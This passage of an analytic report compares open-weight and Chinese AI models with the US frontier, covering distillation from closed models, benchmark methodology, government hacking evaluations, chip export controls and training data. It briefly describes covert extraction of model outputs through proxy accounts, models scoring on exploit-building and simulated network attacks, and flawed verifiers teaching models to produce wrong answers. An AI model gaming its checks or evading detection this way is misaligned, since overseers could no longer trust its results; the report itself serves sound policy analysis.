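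OpenAI's "mini" models are another clue, since OpenAI probably distils them from its larger ones. Ho notes that people comparing answers side by side preferred GPT-5 to GPT-5 mini only 56 percent of the time. But GPT-5 mini scores 146 on Epoch AI's index and GPT-5 scores 150, a gap about half as large as the one between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. People asking everyday questions may not notice what a distilled model has lost.

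This patchy evidence is the main basis for Ho's estimate that copying saves several-fold but probably not tenfold. The estimate fits the remaining five- to eightfold gap between Kimi K2.5 and GPT-5, but this is weak evidence because other things could explain the gap. A follower also needs its own large-scale reinforcement learning, since a student model trained only on finished solutions gets little practice in recovering from its own mistakes.

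Buying a model's outputs is cheap. DeepSeek's 800,000 examples come to about 4 billion tokens, which would cost $60,000 at K3's output price of $15 per million. Even the 100 billion tokens that Ho thinks MiniMax may have got from Anthropic's Claude would cost $1.5 million, or about 1 percent of what MiniMax spent on research computing in a year. A leader therefore cannot raise prices enough to stop distillation without driving away its ordinary customers, so it has to detect the copying or refuse access.

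### The accusations

Anthropic has accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of training on Claude's outputs. According to Denain and Wu, Anthropic said MiniMax alone had extracted over 13 million exchanges. In July 2026, days after Moonshot announced K3, White House science adviser Michael Kratsios said Moonshot had built a sophisticated platform to copy Anthropic's Fable model while evading detection. Fedasiuk reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had threatened sanctions the day before, saying the government was finding "watermarks" of American models in many Chinese ones.

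In November, the House Homeland Security Committee and the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party found that much of China's apparent progress depends on capabilities extracted from American models. They cited federal investigations, which had concluded that major Chinese developers used proxy networks and fraudulent accounts to collect those models' outputs. The committees also found that American firms help supply the data used to train Chinese models.

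DeepSeek has answered the older charge that it copied OpenAI. Guo and colleagues say that DeepSeek pre-trained V3 on ordinary web pages and e-books and did not deliberately include text from OpenAI's models. They concede that some pages contained many answers written by those models, so V3 may have learned from them indirectly. They also repeated R1-Zero's method on a Qwen model that Alibaba had released before o1 existed, and its AIME score rose from about 8 to 22 percent.

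That experiment is good evidence that a model can learn to reason without copying o1, but 22 percent is far below R1's 80. DeepSeek's statement about its data also covers only V3's pre-training, so it doesn't address Anthropic's later accusation about Claude.

Large-scale copying probably happened. Anthropic, which can see its own customers' traffic, says it did, and federal investigators reached a similar conclusion. But Anthropic competes with the companies it accuses, and the number of exchanges is a poor measure of how much they helped. A resemblance between models is even weaker evidence. Z.ai's GLM-5 often identifies itself as Claude, but Denain and Wu note that it could have learned this from the many AI-written pages on the web.

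The claim that much of China's progress rests on copying is harder to support. Distillation matters a great deal if it cuts costs several-fold, but Chinese developers still need good engineers, their own reinforcement learning and tens of millions of dollars of computing. Fedasiuk therefore seems right to expect that stopping the copying would "slow, not stop" Chinese progress.

Every major lab, in China or elsewhere, uses distillation, usually on its own models. Fortune reports that the American company Thinking Machines generated early training data for its Inkling model with Kimi K2.5. Fedasiuk would therefore punish the fraud and leave distillation legal, since a ban would be unenforceable. A customer who buys a million answers legitimately can train on them later, and the seller may never find out.

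### Can a copier overtake the leader?

None of DeepSeek's student models matched R1 on any of the tests when each model had one attempt per problem. One would expect this if a student mainly learns to imitate its teacher. But a developer can continue with reinforcement learning after distillation, and then nothing limits the student to the teacher's level. Guo and colleagues skipped that stage and say it could have improved their students substantially.

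A student can also learn from several teachers. DeepSeek made V4 by training separate specialists in fields such as mathematics and coding, then distilling all of them into one model. A follower could similarly distill the best mathematics model from one American company and the best coding model from another into a single model with broader abilities than either. But it would need a cruder method, because the method in *DeepSeek-V4* requires each teacher's output probabilities, and a closed service gives its customers little more than text.

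To stay ahead, a follower needs compute or ideas of its own. In the earlier example, the follower had a tenth of the leader's compute and still needed 2.5 times what it had, even after copying cut the requirement to a quarter. To catch up, it would need methods 2.5 times as efficient as the leader's, and it would have to keep them secret. Once it passed the leader, it would lose the saving from copying and again be competing with a tenth of the compute.

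Ho doesn't rule out a follower overtaking the leader. A follower that catches up cheaply has more money left for research, and another breakthrough as large as reasoning models could come from anywhere.

A leader can also withhold its best model, so that followers can distil only from weaker ones. In the same example, copying cut the lag from 13 months to five, so withholding could add back at most eight months. The actual increase would be smaller, because followers would still learn from older models and from whatever the leader's researchers published or let slip.

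Withholding also works only if every company with a comparable model does it, because a developer that cannot get Claude's outputs can use GPT's instead. A leader that withholds access gives up revenue that would have paid for its next model, so it has a strong reason to sell to at least some customers. Any of those customers could be a source of training data, especially if the leader cannot tell a real customer from a proxy.

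Small groups would hardly notice. They can distil from K3 or any other open-weight model, with its full probabilities and nobody monitoring them.

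## How far behind the followers are

Published estimates of the lag range from about one to ten months, mainly because researchers use different tests and convert scores into months in different ways. GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that Z.ai released on 16 June 2026, shows how much these choices matter. Z.ai placed its coding ability between Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Opus 4.8. The blogger yaroslavvb, in *How far behind is open-source AI?*, compared it with closed models on an index from the testing company Artificial Analysis. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) and its American counterpart, CAISI, ran their own tests, which they reported in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* and *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), respectively.

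| Comparison | Closed model that GLM-5.2 matched | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Z.ai, coding | Between Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 | 3 weeks to 2 months |
| yaroslavvb, Artificial Analysis index | GPT-5.4 | 3.4 months |
| AISI, short hacking tasks | Claude Opus 4.6 | 4 months |
| CAISI, hacking | Claude Opus 4.6 | 4 months |
| CAISI, overall ability | GPT-5.2 | 6 months |
| AISI, simulated network attack | Claude Opus 4.5 | Almost 7 months |

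Z.ai was advertising its own product, but even the other figures differ by a factor of two.

### From scores to months

Raw benchmark scores are hard to compare. Going from 40 to 50 percent on a hard test may take more improvement than going from 80 to 95 percent on an easy one, and few models have scores on all the same tests. Epoch AI and CAISI both handle this with item response theory, which examiners use to compare students who took different exams.

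Epoch AI's version gives each model an ability A, and each benchmark a difficulty D and a slope s. It then predicts

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−s(A − D))).

A model whose ability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50 percent. The slope determines how quickly scores rise with ability. With a hypothetical slope of 0.1, a model 10 points above the difficulty should score 73 percent, and one 10 points below it should score 27 percent. A computer searches for the abilities, difficulties and slopes that best reproduce all the recorded scores. The newsletter post *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026) gives the example of Claude 3 Opus. Its ability on Anthropic's version of the scale predicts a score slightly below 50 percent on the science test GPQA Diamond, and it scored 50.4 percent.

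CAISI's scale resembles chess ratings. An extra 400 points multiplies a model's odds of solving a task by ten, which would raise an even chance to 91 percent.

Both scales assume that a model's skills mostly rise together. If a model is excellent at web programming and poor at hacking, its single ability figure is an average that describes neither skill well.

Researchers usually measure a follower's lag by finding when the leader was at the follower's present level. Defenders would rather know when followers will reach the leader's present level, but that requires a forecast. The two measures can differ widely when the leader has just made a large jump. In July 2026, scaling01 put Kimi K3 about five months behind by the first measure, but expected Chinese developers to need 9 to 11 months to match Anthropic's Mythos Preview.

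The lag also depends on the day it is measured. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, the AI researcher Sebastian Raschka (2026) counts the lag from the first day a publicly available closed model reached an open model's score. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when Moonshot published its weights on 4 November, and 93 days behind on 3 December because no better open model had come out in the meantime. If a follower released a model every three months, each two months behind on its first day, the lag would average 3.5 months over all days, but only two months if measured on release days.

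The estimated lag also depends on how near-ties are counted. Epoch AI counts an open model as having caught up unless the closed model is clearly better, allowing for error in both scores. Using that rule, it estimated a lag of four months for early 2026. The estimate would have been six months if the rule had required the open model's score to be strictly higher.

### General ability

In October 2025, Epoch AI estimated that open-weight models had trailed the frontier by an average of 3.5 months since January 2023, with a 90 percent interval of 1.1 to 5.3 months. The lag disappeared in 2024 when Meta's open-weight Llama 3.1 405B matched Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and returned when OpenAI released o1-mini that September.

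The increase to four months in May 2026 is weak evidence that the lag is growing. The first estimate is an average over levels of ability across almost three years, while the second is an average over the days from January to May 2026. Four months is also well within the first estimate's interval.

The seven-month average for Chinese models covers 2023 to the end of 2025, and the lag ranged from four to 14 months. The longest lag was behind GPT-4, which no Chinese model surpassed until May 2024. Nearly all leading Chinese models are open-weight, but the Chinese average differs from the open-weight average partly because it leaves out Llama 3.1 and partly because Epoch AI used a stricter rule for it, treating two models as equal only if their scores were within one point. At the end of 2025, no Chinese model had passed OpenAI's o3, which was then eight months old.

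CAISI's estimates for 2026 are similar. It tested DeepSeek V4 Pro in April and put it about eight months behind the US frontier, according to Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation*. It put GLM-5.2, which came out two months later, six months behind.

All these lags concern models that need expensive servers. Someone who wants to run a model privately on a home computer has to wait longer. Epoch AI's list of findings, *Open-weight models*, includes an August 2025 estimate that models small enough for a consumer graphics chip match the frontier within a year.

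### Kimi K3

When Moonshot announced Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026, many people thought China had caught up. On the 35 benchmarks Moonshot published, K3 beat Claude Opus 4.8 on 30, GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 and Claude Fable 5 on 12. It came third on Artificial Analysis's main index. By scaling01's calculation, that put it only 1.2 to 1.6 months behind.

On Epoch AI's index, by contrast, scaling01 calculated an ability of 155.5 for K3 from the first available scores, which put it 4.4 to 5.3 months behind. On FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, K3 did worse than GPT-5.2 Pro, which was then seven months old.

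K3 was weaker still at hacking, according to *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). One test, ExploitBench, measures how far a model gets towards a working attack using each of 41 known flaws in the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. K3 scored 32 percent, against 24 percent for GLM-5.2. K3 never achieved the most serious outcome, running code of the attacker's choice on the target, whereas the best American models did so for 20 of the 41 flaws on average.

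The two institutes also had K3 attack "The Last Ones", a simulated company network of about 20 machines. The attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. K3 reached step 17 on average, while the best American models reached step 28.5. But K3 completed the whole attack in one of its ten attempts, so an attacker who can keep trying might not need a better model.

These results conflict because the indexes measure different things. Agent tasks and short coding problems make up 58 percent of Artificial Analysis's index, and Moonshot's 35 benchmarks included no tests of hacking, biology or chemistry. scaling01 therefore treats the Artificial Analysis index as a measure of everyday usefulness. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), at the research firm SemiAnalysis, write in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* that K3 may outscore Fable 5 on their own tests, but that they still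 prefer Fable for daily work, partly because of the tools Anthropic has built around it.

Moonshot may also have tuned K3 to popular benchmarks. In *Import AI 465*, Jack Clark suspects this because K3 is brittle in some respects despite its high scores. Clark co-founded Anthropic, which competes with Moonshot. Distillation could produce a similar pattern if Moonshot copied some skills more thoroughly than others.

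K3 is a good reason not to infer a lead in a dangerous skill from a general ranking. Anyone who judged the American lead in hacking by the Artificial Analysis index in July would have wrongly concluded that it was nearly gone.

### Hacking

AISI's July 2026 estimate of 4 to 7 months combines two kinds of test. The shorter end comes from 70 separate tasks, such as finding a flaw in a program, which range in difficulty from technical novice level to that of an expert with ten years' experience. The longer end comes mainly from a simulated network called "The Last Ones", where GLM-5.2 got about as far as Claude Opus 4.5. AISI puts less weight on the second result because it has far fewer simulated networks than tasks. It also cannot tell whether GLM-5.2 stalled because it was bad at hacking or at following a long plan.

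The lag had shrunk from the 6 to 10 months estimated for open models released from January to September 2025. But GLM-5.2 had only matched closed models from February or earlier. In April, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 had made some of the largest jumps AISI had seen, and AISI could not predict from its tests how soon an open model would repeat them.

By October an open model had probably done so. *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Barry) reports that Z.ai's GLM-5.3 matched the closed frontier of 6 to 7 months earlier on a hacking version of Epoch AI's index. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, count back from October to March or April, around the time Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic's researchers also found GLM-5.3 similarly strong at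 building exploits.

Epoch AI's estimate of the lag looks longer than AISI's, but much of the difference may come from when the lag was measured. GLM-5.3 was already out by 21 August, when Cloutier and colleagues discussed it. At release, it was probably no more than about five months behind.

AISI tested Kimi K3.1 Pro on three new simulated networks with stronger defences. The model did about as well as Claude Mythos 5, which represented the closed frontier of June 2026, though neither completed the hardest network. Moonshot published Kimi's weights in November, about five months later. AISI concludes in *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) that the gap has "broadly held" since July.

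Measuring the lag by ability alone also leaves out price. At the developers' advertised prices, one long attempt to attack a simulated network cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro. An attacker might therefore prefer about 70 attempts with DeepSeek's model to one attempt, for the same money, with the more capable Claude Opus 4.5.

### Tests that developers can train for

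Developers can train models on public benchmark questions, deliberately or by accident. Epoch AI warns that open models tend to do worse on private tests, so its index may understate their lag.

A 2026 analysis of 17 benchmarks tried to measure this effect. For each benchmark, the analysts noted when the first closed model and the first open model passed each of a series of scores, usually five percentage points apart. Open models were 4 to 6 months behind on the nine public benchmarks and 8 to 10 months behind on the eight private ones.

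CAISI's scores for GLM-5.2 show a similar pattern. GPT-5.5 was less than two months older.

| Test | GLM-5.2 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Competition mathematics (OTIS AIME 2025) | 98.6% | 100% |
| Graduate-level science (GPQA Diamond) | 91.4% | 95.5% |
| Fixing software (SWE-Bench Verified) | 75.3% | 81.0% |
| Rewriting programs in another language (PortBench) | 41.7% | 78.0% |
| Building exploits (ExploitBench) | 21.4% | 40.7% |
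| Hacking puzzles (CTF-Archive) | 39.3% | 70.5% |

The mathematics test is now so easy that it hardly distinguishes the two models. GLM-5.2 did badly on PortBench, the only private test in the table. But the last two tests are public and also show wide gaps, so practice on public questions is only part of the explanation. Harder tests may also leave the leaders more room to score higher.

Private tests can also exaggerate the lag. Some testers run Chinese models through outside hosting companies to keep their questions secret, and faulty set-ups at those companies can make a model perform worse. OpenAI had access to some of FrontierMath, which may have helped its scores. Developers of closed models also tend to have more models in each comparison, which gives them more chances to pass a threshold early by luck.

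A test that nobody is likely to train for would avoid some of these problems. Epoch AI made one from 60 photographs of people assembling IKEA furniture, and reported that open models were about seven months behind on it in September 2026.

### Objections to CAISI's figures

DeepSeek estimates that V4 is three to six months behind the frontier, while CAISI estimates eight months. CAISI's higher estimate invites suspicion because CAISI is part of the Commerce Department, which also runs the chip controls, and a long lag makes those controls look successful.

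The main technical objection is that CAISI's scores differ from other people's. Critics noticed that CAISI scored Claude Opus 4.6 at 63 percent on the puzzle test ARC-AGI-2, while the test's organisers scored it at about 69 percent. For GPT-5.5, the figures were 79 and 85 percent. CAISI acknowledges that its scores on SWE-Bench Verified also tend to be low. It thinks the likely reasons are its prompts, the software it puts around each model and its limits on how much text a model may generate.

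These differences lowered the scores of American models too, so they don't show that CAISI exaggerates the lag. A limit on how much text a model can generate could still lower Chinese models' scores more, because they often need longer reasoning to reach the same answer.

CAISI's report on GLM-5.2 addresses some of these worries. CAISI ran the model on its own servers and reproduced the scores Z.ai published for two tests. For mathematics, it used a prompt Z.ai recommended; the scores would have been 5 to 10 percent lower without it. CAISI also disabled some safeguards on the American models so that refusals would not lower their scores. This gave them little unfair advantage, because GLM-5.2 never refused an exploit task in CAISI's safeguard tests.

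PortBench is harder to assess because outsiders cannot check it. But AISI reached the same result as CAISI on hacking with a different set of tasks. This is good evidence for CAISI's hacking estimate, though it provides little evidence about whether DeepSeek V4 Pro is eight months behind.

K3's place on CAISI's hacking scale is much less certain. Because of how Moonshot hosted the model, the institutes could run only a few tests, and K3's overall hacking score is based on ExploitBench alone. Missing results can make a lag look longer or shorter than it is. In October 2025, Epoch AI had too few results to score some recent open models, including OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, and noted that this probably made the lag look larger than it was.

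### A forecast and its result

The forecast for Mythos Preview offers a rare chance to check a predicted lag. Anthropic announced the model on 7 April 2026 but gave it only to selected organisations. scaling01 converted its score from Anthropic's scale to Epoch AI's and got 161 (range 158 to 166). If their trends continued, Moonshot would reach that score on 23 December 2026 and Z.ai on 31 December, between eight and nine months after the announcement. The uncertainty ranges for the two companies together ran from about 7 to 12 months.

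Kimi K3.1 Pro probably reached that level at the early end of the range. Moonshot published its weights just under seven months after Anthropic's announcement, and the model then matched Claude Fable 5.1 on Artificial Analysis's Progress Index. Fable 5.1 scores 166 on Epoch AI's index, according to Mantell and Stewart.

The check is indirect because it converts a score on Artificial Analysis's main index to Epoch AI's scale. K3 had looked much better on Artificial Analysis's index than on Epoch AI's, and converting its score overestimated its ability by about three points. If the conversion overestimated K3.1 Pro by the same amount, its corrected score would be about 163, still above Mythos Preview's. The forecast was therefore reasonable, though it predicted slightly slower progress than occurred.

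### Models that leaders have not released

Every measurement so far starts the clock when a leader announces or releases a model, but the leader has usually had it for some time. Anthropic's staff could use a version of Mythos Preview from 24 February 2026. The public got nothing comparable until 9 June, when Anthropic released Fable 5, which scores 160 on Epoch AI's index. If K3.1 Pro was the first open-weight model at about that level, the lag was

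- 8.3 months from the first use inside Anthropic,
- 6.9 months from the announcement of Mythos Preview,
- 4.9 months from the release of Fable 5.

The first figure should matter most to a rival state, because Anthropic could use the model for its own research from February. The second is closer to the lag that matters for defence, because the selected organisations could start looking for flaws in April. Most published lags correspond to the third.

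Delays before release predate Mythos. Cloutier and colleagues note that OpenAI waited 218 days after it finished training GPT-4 to release it. They estimate the equivalent delay for Mythos at about 114 days, even if Anthropic finished training it in mid-February and the delay is counted until the release of Fable 5. A constant delay would make every lag look too short but wouldn't affect the trend. But if leaders delay releases longer than they used to, followers will seem to be catching up even when they are not.

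That may be happening now. Axios reported in November 2026 that Anthropic and OpenAI both had models far more powerful than their public ones, and that many employees doubted these could be released safely. Nobody outside the companies can say how many months this adds. Chinese developers may have unreleased models too, but scaling01 thinks they spend less time on safety testing, which would shorten their delays.

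### Whether the lag is shrinking

Estimates of the lag depend on the measure and the starting point. On Artificial Analysis's index, yaroslavvb finds that DeepSeek-V3 was almost ten months behind. A month later, R1 matched several scores of o1-preview, which was then about four months old. The lag will therefore tend to shrink in a trend that starts with V3, but may grow in one that starts with R1.

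| Measure | Earlier lag | Latest lag | Trend |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, open-weight models | 3.5 months (2023–2025) | 4 months (early 2026) | Roughly stable |
| Epoch AI, Chinese models | 14 months (May 2024) | About 8 months (December 2025) | Shorter, but unsteady |
| CAISI, overall ability | 8 months (April 2026) | 6 months (June 2026) | Shrinking, from two models |
| Raschka, at release | 130 days (January 2025) | 64 days (November 2026) | Shrinking since R1 |
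| Eight private benchmarks | Shortest in January 2025 | 8–10 months (2026) | Growing |
| AISI, hacking | 6–10 months (2025) | 4–7 months (July 2026) | Shrank, then broadly stable |

Epoch AI has published only one estimate of the hacking lag, which is not enough to show a trend. Raschka's figures also look less striking over a longer period. Llama 3.1 405B was 71 days behind in July 2024, about as far behind as K3.1 Pro was more than two years later.

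Cloutier and colleagues make the strongest claim that the lag is shrinking. They divide the history of language models into three eras and measure how long open models took to match the first important closed model of each. This took 8.5 months in the era of reasoning models, which began with o1-preview, and 4.8 months in the era of agents, counting from Claude Opus 4.5. They say the time has halved with each era. But three eras are a small sample, and the result depends heavily on which model is counted as the first of an era. If the last era begins with GPT-5.2, which did better on their tests, open models took six months to catch up.

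Mozilla, a software maker that campaigns for open-source AI, uses data from the evaluator METR to compare the length of the tasks that open and closed models can complete. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) puts open models 4.4 months behind and finds that their task length doubles every 3.9 months, against 5.5 months for closed models. If both rates continued, open models would catch up in about 11 months. But on Epoch AI's index, scaling01's trend lines for open and closed models never cross. Such extrapolations depend too much on the choice of test to be much use for policy.

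China's followers are also closer to the frontier than America's. On 3 December, the best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind the frontier on Raschka's measure, while China's K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind. A ban on publishing American weights would therefore do almost nothing to lengthen the lag at present.

The gap in ability is probably widening even where the time lag is stable. Epoch AI's index rose about nine points in the eight months from GPT-5 to GPT-5.5 Pro. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that the index then rose 14 points in the five months from Fable 5 to Claude Fable 5.2, which set a record of 174. At the recent pace, a follower four months behind would be about 11 points below the leader, compared with an average of eight points in early 2026.

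## Whether chips, data and know-how still hold followers back

Chinese developers have stayed within months of the frontier even though the United States has restricted their access to advanced chips since October 2022. They can evidently get the few thousand chips needed to match an existing model, but they have much more trouble getting the hundreds of thousands that American companies use to develop the next one and serve customers.

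### The chip rules

On 7 October 2022 the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) restricted the sale of advanced AI chips and chipmaking equipment to China. A year later BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) tightened the limits and barred Nvidia from selling the H800 to China. DeepSeek still trained V3 on H800s in 2024, presumably because it had bought them before the new limits took effect. Chips last for years, so a new rule can be slow to affect the models a country produces.

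BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) would have extended export licensing to most of the world, but the Trump administration never enforced it and then loosened the rules for China. Since 15 January 2026, under BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), officials have decided case by case whether Nvidia may sell its H200 chip to China. Previously, they would normally have refused. An American laboratory must test samples from each shipment, and the exports must not delay American orders. Total shipments to China may not exceed half of what American customers receive.

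That cap is generous, since it lets Nvidia sell China one H200 for every two it sells to American customers. At ninefold yearly growth, a twofold advantage in compute is a lead of less than four months. If Nvidia sold China the maximum, the American lead would therefore have to rest mainly on newer chips, which China still cannot buy.

Few H200s have reached mainland China, and Beijing is now as much of an obstacle as Washington. In mid-July, Jeffrey Kessler, who runs BIS, called exports up to then "minimal", according to AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026). Nvidia sold China $2.4 billion worth of licensed chips in the quarter to 25 October, but has since stopped shipping them without explaining why. AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026) also reports that about 600,000 H200s were sitting in Hong Kong because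 Beijing would not approve large-scale imports.

These figures are hard to reconcile because, at a hypothetical $30,000 per chip, $2.4 billion would buy only 80,000 H200s. The stockpile may be smaller than reported, or it may include chips that Nvidia has not yet counted as sold.

Several large Chinese internet companies obtained about 10,000 H200s each, which is enough to follow the leaders. An H200 does arithmetic as fast as an H800, so DeepSeek's figures for V3 can be used to estimate training time on H200s. If Kimi K3's pre-training took about 2.1 × 10²⁵ operations, it would need about 17 million chip-hours, or ten weeks on 10,000 H200s. The largest known AI data centre, with the capacity of 1.5 million H100s, could in principle do the same work in about 11 hours.

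### Who has the computing power

Nobody has an exact count of each country's AI chips. The AI Futures Project estimated that the United States had five times as many advanced chips as China, and Parrack estimated that it had nine times as much AI compute. The research firm Rhodium Group found that China's construction of AI infrastructure was only 15 to 20 percent of the American level, according to *China’s tech giants double AI spending to $139bn* (2026). These estimates imply that China has, or is building, between 10 and 17 percent of the two countries' combined total.

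Rhodium's estimate is the most recent, but it is a poor measure of computing power because a Chinese company may get less computing for its money. The other estimates leave out the chips that Chinese companies rent abroad if they count only chips inside China.

Chinese spending on AI infrastructure is growing quickly, though the growth may soon slow. Rhodium expects 13 listed Chinese companies to increase their spending by 103 percent in 2026, to 932 billion yuan ($139 billion), and by roughly 30 percent in 2027, to more than 1.2 trillion yuan. Revenue from the companies' AI labs covers less than 8 percent of this year's spending, and Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent are all spending more cash than they take in.

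Logan Wright, a partner at Rhodium, thinks financing will "be probably more decisive" than chips in the long run. *China's AI financing gap* (Stan, 2026) quotes DeepSeek's founder as saying, "We simply can't afford to train the largest models." But export controls contribute to this shortage of money, because they raise the price of computing in China and because a lab that cannot get enough chips to serve its customers earns less to spend on its next model.

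### Renting and smuggling

Until November 2026 a Chinese company could legally rent chips that it was barred from importing. BIS had advised in 2009, and again in 2014, that providing computing power over a network was not an export, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). A data centre in Malaysia could therefore buy Nvidia's best chips and sell time on them to a customer in Beijing.

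In November, BIS (2026) announced a rule to stop companies from getting round the chip controls in this way, and it took effect on the 19th. As Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains, a supplier now needs a licence if it knows that its chips will go into a data centre that provides "significant" computing power to Chinese-owned companies. The threshold is 12 million total processing performance (TPP), which is a chip's speed in trillions of operations a second multiplied by the number of bits in each number it works with.

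An H200 counts for about 15,800 units, so a Chinese customer can use about 760 of them at one data centre before the rule applies. DeepSeek's V3 cluster would have been 2.7 times the limit, but a company that stayed just below the limit could repeat V3's final training run in about five months.

A company can also rent from several data centres. The rule counts them together if they are networked to work as one, which a large training run would normally require. But experimenting and serving customers can be done at separate sites, so a follower could rent several sites for that work and reserve its chips at home for training.

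According to *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026), exporters also need licences to ship advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. The rule exempts US-headquartered companies from this requirement if they file monthly reports. It also exempts computing for the recommendation systems of online shops and social media. Inspectors may find it hard to tell from outside whether a chip is being used to recommend videos or to train a language model.

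Smuggling is much harder to measure. *U.S. tightens controls on remote access to AI technology amid Nvidia fallout* (McQue, 2026) reports that US officials suspect Megaspeed, a data-centre company in Singapore, of selling Chinese firms remote access to American chips. The same month, the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party alleged that China uses sophisticated smuggling networks (summarised in *US Congressional Committee accuses China of using smuggling and industrial-scale fraud*, 2026). Amodei guesses that smugglers might move tens of thousands of chips, but not millions. If he is right, a few Chinese labs would have enough chips to follow the leaders, but China would still have far fewer chips in total.

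Kimi K3 shows how little outsiders know about which chips Chinese labs use. Moonshot announced the model two days after Kessler told Congress that hardly any H200s had reached China. Moonshot must therefore have trained it mostly on other chips, such as older Nvidia chips, chips in another country, smuggled chips or Chinese ones. Each possibility points to a different weakness in the controls, and counting licensed exports would not have revealed any of them.

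### Chinese-made chips

If China could make enough good chips itself, American export rules would stop mattering. By August 2026 Chinese manufacturers had taken most of the home market from Nvidia, according to James (2026), *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*. But when the American and Chinese governments both keep Nvidia out, Chinese firms can win the market without making enough chips to meet demand.

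In June 2025, Kessler estimated before Congress that Huawei, the leading Chinese designer of AI chips, could make no more than 200,000 of them that year. Even if each had matched an H100, together they would have had about 13 percent of the capacity of today's largest data centre. Huawei's output has presumably grown since, but the controls on chipmaking equipment still make expansion difficult.

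Beijing's refusal to import H200s in bulk is ambiguous evidence. Officials may think Chinese chips are nearly good enough, or they may accept a shortage now because guaranteed customers will help Chinese chipmakers improve. The second explanation fits better, since Chinese companies' demand for computing is still growing and several of them bought the American chips when they could.

### Why compute matters after training

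A follower that has trained a good model still needs chips to run it. Running a model takes about two operations per active parameter for each token it reads or writes, a third of what training takes per token. So once a company has processed three times as many tokens for customers as it used in training, it has used as much computing to serve the model as to train it. If K3 was trained on 33 trillion tokens, its developer would reach that point after processing about 100 trillion tokens for customers.

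Memory also limits how many copies of a model a company can run. An H200 holds 141 gigabytes, so one copy of K3, at 2.8 terabytes, needs at least 20 chips. A company with 10,000 H200s could load at most 500 copies, although each can serve many people at once.

Training also increasingly resembles serving customers, because a model has to generate many answers during reinforcement learning. An agent learning office work may need hundreds of steps for a single attempt. Experiments, reinforcement learning and paying customers compete for the same chips, so a popular model can slow work on its successor. Moonshot suspended new subscriptions after K3's launch, which is good evidence that it was short of computing power even though it had managed to train the model.

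### Text for pre-training

Models also need text to learn from, and they use far more than they used to. Epoch AI found in August 2025 that the ratio of training tokens to active parameters in open-weight models had grown 3.1-fold a year since 2022. Recent models had about 400 tokens per parameter, while Google DeepMind's 2022 "Chinchilla" study recommended roughly 20 for getting the best performance out of a fixed amount of training compute.

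Developers exceed the recommended ratio because it ignores the cost of running the model afterwards. Let *r* be the number of tokens per active parameter. The rule that training takes six operations per parameter and token then gives

active parameters ≈ √(C / 6r), tokens ≈ √(C × r / 6).

If a developer keeps its training compute *C* the same and raises *r* twentyfold, the model becomes about 4.5 times smaller and needs about 4.5 times as much text. The smaller model is somewhat worse than the best one the developer could have trained with that compute, but each answer takes about 4.5 times less computing. This suits a company with few chips and plenty of text.

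If the ratio kept growing 3.1-fold a year, developers would soon run short of text. Even a developer whose compute never increased would need 1.8 times as much text each year. But DeepSeek's ratio grew more slowly, from 400 tokens per active parameter for V3 to about 670 for V4 about sixteen months later. Counting only active parameters also makes the ratio look more extreme than it is for mixture-of-experts models. V3 trained on 22 tokens for each of its 671 billion total parameters, which is close to the Chinchilla figure.

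A shortage of training text would affect leaders and followers alike, since they can collect the same public web pages. It might even help followers if it kept leaders from making good use of their extra chips.

### Practice environments

Data for reinforcement learning is harder to get, because it comes from practice environments that somebody has to build. Each environment consists of a task, a simulated workplace where the model can attempt it, and a *verifier* that checks the result. For example, the task might be to correct a company's accounts in a copy of its bookkeeping software, and the verifier would check the final balances. If the verifier accepts wrong answers, the model learns to produce them.

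Good verifiers are hard to write. When OpenAI checked 138 problems from SWE-bench Verified, a widely used programming test, it found serious faults in 59.4 percent of them and stopped using the test. Huxiu's *AI 数据公司凶猛* (2026), an article on a Chinese business site, gives this example and describes the new industry that makes such data. China's data companies are six months to a year behind Silicon Valley's. A record of how a person used some software costs 1,000 to 3,000 yuan, and a complete record of a complicated job can cost about 10,000 yuan. At 3,000 yuan each, 10,000 of the simpler records would cost about $4.5 million, nearly as much as V3's final training run.

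Chinese labs do not always get the quality of data they pay for. Huxiu's *大模型数据的隐秘江湖* (2026) describes a 5 million yuan order that passed through so many subcontractors that the people doing the work got 1.5 to 3 yuan per item. About 5 percent of the result was carefully labelled, and the rest was filler. Buyers now train models with and without a supplier's data to see whether it helps, and they blacklist suppliers whose data doesn't. These tests protect buyers from bad data but use scarce computing power.

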